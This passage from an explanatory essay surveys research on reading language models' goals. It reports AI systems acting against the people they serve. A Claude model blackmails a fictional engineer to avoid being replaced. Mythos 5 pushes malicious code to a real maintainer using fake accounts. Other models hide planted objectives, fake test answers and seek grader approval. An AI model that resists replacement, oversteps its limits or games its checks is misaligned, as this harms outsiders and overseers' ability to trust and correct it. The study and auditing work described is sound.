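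Kroll could turn this argument against the developers. A developer needs grounds for judging a system fit for use, and it lacks some of them if it can't tell what the system pursues. Releasing the system anyway starts to look like what he called malpractice. On this reading, a company that admits it can't read its system's goals bears more responsibility.

Safety researchers mostly don't dispute this. Amodei, who runs a company that sells such systems, called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", at least once they become central to the economy and national security. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI. Gao and Wolitzky reach a milder conclusion in their model, that a trainer who is pessimistic enough about how training will affect the agent may do best not to train it.

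Kroll's reply needs a qualification, because developers can have grounds for deploying a system that don't depend on knowing its goal. If a chatbot can only draft letters and a clerk checks each one, a wrong goal can't do much damage. These grounds become weaker as the company lets the system do more without checking. Besides asking about the goal itself, a regulator can therefore ask what the system could do if its goal were bad.

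Holding developers responsible also doesn't give them the missing knowledge. If a court makes a developer pay for any harm its agent causes, the developer has a strong reason to find out why the agent misbehaved. But it may not be able to, and it may release the next version without knowing whether the problem is gone. Meeting Kroll's demand for reasons would show the public whom to hold to account, but the developer would still have to work from the same 12,301 numbers, or billions of them.

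### Do language models have goals?

Some critics don't think these systems pursue anything, so they see no learned goals to read. Kroll considers it a category error to treat an instrument as if it held values. Salvaggio attributes a language model's alarming behaviour to the text it was given, which it continued in a similar vein.

Many researchers reply that they mean something modest by words like "goal" and "motivation". *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for high-level features inside a model that shape its output, and explicitly makes no claim about felt desires. Others use such words only to predict behaviour, just as people say a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees without supposing that any part of it corresponds to a wish.

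Langosco and colleagues found a way to test, in a small case, whether a program is pursuing a goal. They calculated how probable its route through a grid of squares would be if it were heading for a particular square, and how probable if it were only carrying out fixed movements. For a program that reliably travelled to where the target used to be, they found a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal, although the wrong one. The probability was about 7% for a program that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method requires a list of possible goals and the likelihood of each, so they say it quickly becomes unworkable for large systems. Nobody has used it to settle whether a language model is pursuing a goal.

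The underdetermination argument would still hold if the critics were right, because "goal" can be replaced with "rule for behaving" throughout. Two rules that agree in every training situation get the same feedback, so the developer doesn't know which one the system will follow in a new situation.

The critics' view would change how much damage to expect. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable system only causes accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. That worry depends on the goal being coherent, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that they assumed a system that searches would have coherent goals. The CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt this, since one part of it favoured the wall and another ran straight through it. A language model might likewise have habits that vary with the conversation and never form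 a plan. That would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast considerably, but it would not make the model's behaviour easier to predict from its training records.

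## How far can a model's goals be read today?

Researchers can't determine what a model pursues from its training records, so they study the finished model. They often practise on a model that has deliberately been given a bad goal, because they can then check whether an investigator has found it.

### Four teams and one planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for example that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. Then they trained it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. One of the invented flaws was that any answer admitting such flaws would score terribly, so secrecy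 also served the objective.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only use it through an interface, as a customer would. Only the first three found the objective.

The fourth team was in the position of Pasquale's borrower. The other teams had worked out the same model's goal, so the fourth team's ignorance came at least partly from lack of access. When a company lets outsiders only chat with its model and then tells them that nobody can know what the model pursues, their ignorance is partly a result of the company's own policy. But four teams is a small sample, and the exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. The data also made the task easier than a real audit, because they included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. Nobody would have written such documents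 about a goal that a model picked up by accident.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, which has public weights. They never rewarded it for exploiting five of the flaws, but it exploited those too, which suggests that it had a general objective rather than separate habits. After they trained it to conceal the objective, it almost never confessed under automated questioning. Having the model complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about the flaws in 11.4% of attempts on the original model but in almost none on the copy.

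Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. While a model processes text, its units produce numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers name each feature by reading the texts that trigger it. One feature became active when the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. This looks like a trace of the objective, but in the ordinary Llama model the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

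### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in AI models for *AuditBench*, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or hostility to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations showing it, and trained the model not to confess by one of two methods, which made 56 models. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one. It could converse with the target and use one extra tool, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

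The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many different opening passages, the target continued them, and the investigator received the results.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and gone through the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the target's activations towards honesty, did harm because the target then often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

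Some of the failures were the investigator's fault. One model was trained to hide its hostility to AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in one run out of 16 by conversation, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had pointed it towards AI policy. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

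Lack of access can keep an investigator ignorant, as it probably did the fourth team, but AuditBench found that an investigator with access to the activations often does little better than one who asks good questions.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether training by reward makes a model seek reward, a disposition that nobody had planted in the models studied. Reward-seeking looks the same as obedience when the grader marks correctly, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to make what the grader would reward differ from what the developers wanted. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that left out safety training, so none of them was the o3 released to the public.

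Simply telling a model what its grader wants works badly, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as if their claims were true. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building a list in Python, called a comprehension, while users preferred a longer loop. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both ways of building the list work, so neither copy had a practical reason to favour one. The measure is

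grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the copies used comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. For the main comparisons, the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% as 0.70.

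The design needs two parties with opposite preferences. An earlier attempt had only one party, OpenAI's leadership, which the researchers had trained a model to please. When the model read that EU law favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must agree and switched to comprehensions.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did across 14 coding tests and three choices of style, whether the documents set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When the documents instead set two of those three against each other, o3's preference for one over the other hardly changed between versions. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have grown too.

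Højmark and colleagues then replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

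The grader's supposed preference made a 16-point difference early in training and a 78-point difference later. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that documents about promises made all the copies somewhat more honest, so the differences between rows are more informative than any single rate.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had each trained to please one known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the three other kinds of task, it rated the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. They blame that model's training, which seems plausible because the model already favoured the grader beforehand. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on their tasks. Training to cheat raised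 the gap from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

This is extensional understanding in Kroll's sense. Without interpreting any weights, the researchers compared what the model did under two conditions, much as an auditor might submit two loan applications that differ in one fact. An ordinary audit would mostly cover cases where the grader and the developers agree, but these researchers built a case in which two possible goals led to different behaviour, as others did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

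The method requires changing the model's weights, even though it doesn't require reading them. The style tests alone required 36 retrained copies of each version, so only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could have run them. Kroll's demand that outsiders be able to examine a controller's reasons would have to include that kind of access. The researchers also had to think of the parties beforehand, so they could have missed a goal that involved none of them.

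The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. The evidence comes from coding tasks, and the rise was weaker and less certain on two of the four main task types. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader raised the untested possibility that the method works only because developers don't yet use such documents in training, so models haven't learned to distrust them.

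### Putting activations into words

If researchers could read a goal directly from a model's activations, they would not have to guess candidate goals first. The need for such a method is growing because a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing, as Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that Anthropic now uses in auditing its models. It takes the activations at one point in a text, which form a long list of numbers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, learns to write a description of the list. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

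error = average squared distance between the original and the recovered activations

share recovered = 1 − error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the pair reduced it to 3, the share would be 0.7. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. This rule doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the researchers start both copies on ordinary summaries of text, add a penalty that keeps the wording natural, and then test whether the descriptions are informative.

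In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half the attempts, the couplet then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because applying the edit to the model changed what it wrote.

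Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked whether Claude registers that it is being tested even when it doesn't write this. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that descriptions suggested it did on 26% of a set of standard coding problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The researchers could not verify the descriptions directly, because nobody can observe what the model registers. They checked instead that the signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

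Anthropic has also found signs that graders influence its models. As Højmark and colleagues recount, a monitor that read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, weighted sums of activations fitted to detect one property. The probes could separate tasks by how easy they were to cheat on, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed the activations away from the pattern for graders, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This may be the closest anyone has come to reading part of a natural goal in a leading model. It shows that information about graders affects what the model does, but not how the model would behave without a grader.

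Another Anthropic technique, the J-lens, came out of a comparison between some of Claude's internal patterns and a theory of conscious thought. Bergmann (2026) points out in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that many people misread the comparison as a claim that Claude is conscious.

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims. For a passage about a dynasty, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text, so they look for repeated themes. More training does not make false claims rarer, a weakness that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also stresses.

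*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, the model had to identify people's native language from essays they had written in English. It did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays, so the method can bring out information that a model holds but can't report when asked. In other tests, however, long training made the descriptions less useful. For example, they named the mathematical technique behind an answer less often, even as the reconstructor recovered the activations more accurately. Training rewards accurate recovery, not usefulness to an auditor, and a verbaliser could score well just by repeating the original text. Rewarding true claims near the end of training reduced false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions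 vague.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that the verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code because they train together. If "harbour" came to stand for doubt, for example, the reconstructor could recover the right numbers while a human reader learned something false. Successful recovery therefore doesn't prove that a description is accurate. The paper proposes training the model itself so that a simple probe can detect chosen kinds of content. In a small test setting, this raised the share of that content that an auditor could check from 37% to 100%. Like the models that developers build to be readable, this method works for content that someone has specified in advance, which does not include a goal nobody intended.

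Developers could also ruin the method by using it in training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that a model rewarded for innocent-looking descriptions might learn to produce them without changing what it does.

### When nobody knows the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI investigators to examine the deceptive model from the four-team exercise. Those investigators found the root of its behaviour more often than investigators with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. This partly answers the question the four teams left open, since access to the inside of a model can be enough, though in this case someone had planted the objective.

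Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for oddities in open models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find what had caused each one. Google's Gemma 3, for example, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers explaining code in which randomNum(10, 2) produces a number from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only one of 30, so the names had caused the error.

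Next, another AI model predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a verbaliser or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, even with predictors from other companies or after a night of automated attempts to find better instructions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the verbaliser's descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

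The tools may still be useful despite this result. Anyone who can run the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect, and knowing which words led to an answer is different from knowing what a model pursues. But people want to read a model's goals mainly to predict what it will do in untried situations, and here the tools did not improve predictions about even a small change to a prompt.

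Tools for reading a model's goals look better than they are when researchers test them on goals planted during training. The researchers know the planted goal, so they can mark each guess right or wrong, and in AuditBench one correct guess out of ten was enough to count as a success. A developer auditing its own model would have ten guesses with no known answer to check them against, and would not know whether there was anything to find.

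Planting a behaviour through narrow training also leaves traces in a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, as AuditBench acknowledges, whereas a goal that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely. Such a goal may be impossible to state in one sentence, because parts of one system can favour different things, as they did in the CoinRun agent.

Planted goals can be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the researchers trained their models to hide them, while a natural goal may be in plain view. Still, a tool that can't find planted goals is unlikely to be dependable on natural ones, so the results on AuditBench's hardest models are discouraging. Success on planted goals is much weaker evidence that a tool will work on natural ones.

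Højmark and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from their test models to o3. They write in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that "on a real model we have no ground truth". They could only predict that o3's behaviour would follow the grader's supposed wishes, and check whether it did. Researchers can test any reading of a natural goal this way, ideally with several methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. Each successful prediction rules out some rival goals, but others will always fit the results equally well.

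Two leading interpretability teams have changed their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components. The team now gives more attention to work that should help within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't write about and tracing its causes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote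 that auditing was "starting to get really hard", as Axios reported, and that keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

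## What do makers find when they investigate a strange behaviour?

Companies also investigate odd behaviour that nobody planted, after it turns up in ordinary use or in a test. Unlike most outside auditors, they have the training records and can rerun or retrain the model. How much this helps depends on the behaviour. OpenAI traced a silly verbal habit to one of its own reward signals, but several investigations prompted by a British cyber test in July 2026 have not established why one model behaved so much worse than the rest.

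### Goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and nobody at OpenAI found the numbers alarming.

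A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more goblins. This time OpenAI's analysts split the answers by the personality the user had selected. One option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt telling the model to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy answers as in the rest (66.7 ÷ 2.5 against 33.3 ÷ 97.5). OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

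A request to be playful doesn't explain why the playfulness took the form of goblins, so the researchers examined the reward signals. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Comparing within a task matters because a request for a fairy tale might produce both more goblins and higher scores for unrelated reasons. The signal OpenAI had created to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the researchers checked.

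The remaining third of the goblin mentions had appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt and found that both grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions in Nerdy answers tripled from 40 to 120 per 10,000, mentions in other answers might have tripled from 0.5 to 1.5. OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but the habit spread to other answers.

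OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the behaviour spread. The reward made the creatures more common in the model's answers, and developers reused some of those answers as examples in later training, which made the model still more likely to mention them. The researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

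OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

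Human decisions explain most of this. People at OpenAI chose to offer the personality, to reward its style and to train new models on old models' answers, although nobody chose the goblin habit itself. Unlike the confident tone in the Price equation example, the habit was directly rewarded. OpenAI didn't explain why a signal meant to encourage nerdiness rewarded goblins so strongly, or what changed inside the model so that training in one setting affected the others. Its evidence for the spread is that two rates rose together. Training the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, would give stronger evidence.

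Only OpenAI could have carried out this investigation, because it needed usage figures for each personality, scored answers from training and the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Outsiders noticed the goblins, and anyone who uses Codex can find the instruction against them, but neither reveals the cause. Publishing the system prompt, one of the things Salvaggio asks of companies, would not have revealed it either, because the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention creatures.

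Even with everything to hand, OpenAI took about four months between first counting uses of "goblin" and retiring the personality. It published its account on 29 April 2026. It was lucky that the habit involved a word, which a computer can count, though somebody still had to think of counting it. A habit of sounding slightly too sure would have been harder to search for.

### Blackmail in an invented company

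The behaviour that Anthropic reported in May 2025 was more disturbing, though the testers had done much to provoke it. They made Claude Opus 4 the assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt also instructed the model to think about how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. According to the passage of Anthropic's report that Willison quotes, the model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied different values.

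Salvaggio argues that the prompt dictated this result, and Anthropic's own description partly supports him. Quartz reported that the company said it had designed the scene so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement", and that such behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances. Salvaggio adds that in another Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude to act boldly in service of its values, and it reported fraud in a fictional drug trial. In his view, the instructions determine whether the model seems like a villain or a whistleblower.

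The 84% rate doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone at a real company, where it could answer an unwelcome email in dozens of ways and would rarely hold such a convenient secret. But the prompt did not determine the outcome, since the model took the other option in 16% of runs. The rate also depended on what the emails said about the replacement's values, though Salvaggio could say that this only shows how closely the output follows the prompt.

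Keeping the scene and changing the training is a better way to separate the prompt's influence from the model's. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to the behaviour a year later in *Teaching Claude Why*. They noted that models from across the industry had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas of this kind. The Claude 4 models were also the first that Anthropic had assessed for such problems during training, and this behaviour was one of several issues it found.

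In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed Claude had originally learned the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival. Its post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better. When Anthropic tried to train the behaviour away, showing Claude examples of good behaviour wasn't enough, and the best methods taught it why the bad behaviour was wrong. If the prompt had dictated the result, the kind of training shouldn't have mattered.

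This explanation is closer to Salvaggio's than the two sides' tone suggests, since both trace the threat to text the model learned from. But Salvaggio sees this as a reason to dismiss the test, while Anthropic sees it as a fault that further training can reduce. Anthropic is right on this point, because a model that can send email could send a real threat, and it wouldn't matter to the engineer that the idea came from science fiction.

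The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence about goblins. Anthropic said "we believe", and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers saying that the model "most likely learned" the behaviour from fiction. A model learning to predict internet text isn't scored for blackmail, so there are no scores to compare as OpenAI did. Each story changes the weights only a little, as do an enormous number of other documents. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text included the stories, which would be very expensive at full size. Anthropic's claim about post-training is much easier to check, because a developer can run the blackmail scene on the model before and after that stage.

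Anthropic selected the text that it trained on and admitted that its post-training had failed to correct the result, so blaming novelists does not remove its responsibility, although it might look like an attempt to do so. The size of the effect remains unexplained, since the stories would have been as consistent with a rate of 20% as they are with 84%.

### One model out of seven

The engineer in the blackmail test was fictional, but a test in July 2026 involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing models' ability to break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project whose maintainer was not part of the test, and it set up fake accounts to press for approval. A human reviewer refused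 the code. The institute found no resulting harm but said that several cases came close to causing it.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges the institute's own part in this. Its staff had deliberately given the models live internet access so that they could download tools. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders, because this had not seemed necessary before. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. In some runs, staff had also given the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible within the rules.

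These decisions explain how a test could reach strangers at all. They don't explain why one model was responsible for almost everything that went wrong, since the others also ran with internet access and without classifiers:

| | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
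| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 had more runs than any other model, but only about a third of the total. Runs are a fairer unit to count than actions, because several of its 17 actions belonged to one long effort. Counted by run, 21% of Mythos 5's were bad, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is still a large difference. If the ten bad runs were drawn at random from the 122, Mythos 5 would have nine or more of them about once in 3,000 draws.

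That figure overstates the certainty, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some models may also have received the faulty instructions more often than others. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received them in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven. But UK AISI says that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

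The security writer Bruce Schneier put more weight on the wording of the prompt, which the institute had published in full. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, as a genie does with a wish. A reader of his blog pointed out that the prompt also told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed. Another reader made the mystification critique bluntly, calling the "runaway AI" framing a way for large companies to escape accountability for their algorithms.

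Anthropic's first statement would have fed that suspicion. As quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said a broader conversation was needed about how to evaluate AI agents safely, which put the emphasis on the test. Four weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed operational security, but also its models' motivated reasoning and readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

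### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". One innocent explanation is that it mistook real people for characters in the exercise. In August UK AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and The Record noted that the institute had received only summaries of the model's reasoning. The institute later got the full reasoning and designed an experiment, which it published on 23 October 2026.

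An agent that works for a long time produces more text than it can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary for the agent to continue from. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the internet was live. An AI simulator with no internet access generated the outside world's responses. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

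With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and against the rules, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

A simple factual mistake can't explain this, because the same model gave the right answer when asked. Schneier's reading fits the evidence somewhat better. Facts about the maintainer had no effect, while an explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs, as one would expect of an agent that obeys rules and ignores their purpose. But the other three runs broke a rule that had no loophole. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would usually put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, not in a summary. A model might obey it more reliably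 there, though the experiment doesn't show that.

Other models did the same thing to a lesser extent. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they had said the attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

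Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of notes for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted in the exercise, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't account for them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it continued the attack, though it had found no evidence for this.

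Their other observation is weaker than it looks. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. But the maintainer was real, so any model that got the answer wrong had to conclude that the maintainer was simulated.

Motivated reasoning also doesn't explain many of the runs. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the question never came up in the model's reasoning, so it hadn't persuaded itself that the attack was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as a lack of caution, which may be more common than motivated reasoning.

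They suggest that the bias may have arisen because training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. They call their evidence indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also had to rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

### Why newer models behaved better

UK AISI then asked how widespread the behaviour was. It wrote 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a clearly specified target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge:

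| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The July incident was therefore neither a freak event nor the inevitable result of giving any model a hard task and an internet connection. The low figures need careful interpretation, though. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more room. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its stated reasons for holding back were mainly practical obstacles, as were those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The stated reasons of Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models were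 mostly that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs here, but often continued the attack in the replays. The replays began from a summary in which the attack was already under way, so they measured whether a model would continue it. XenoSpectrum's summary of the two October investigations reports a similar pattern, in which models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but models that had started almost never stopped.

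According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while UK AISI says that the models may simply have recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models, which makes their low scores weaker evidence. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so nobody knows whether its 32% would be higher or lower on a real network.

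Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the institute. The company confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs and that this had affected real people and organisations. It examined the worst run in detail and then the other eight. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as a Mythos 5 incident it had described in September, though the model had departed somewhat less from its task, since it had tried the permitted methods first.

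The September case was one of four in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an evaluation partner's mistake had connected it to the open internet. Mythos 5 therefore had much better reason in that case to think that nothing was real. But when Anthropic edited the records to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, the model still continued. Two organisations studying different incidents thus found the same bias, though they were not fully independent, as they shared findings during the October work and one of them had made the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the transcripts of the July incident and is due to review them.

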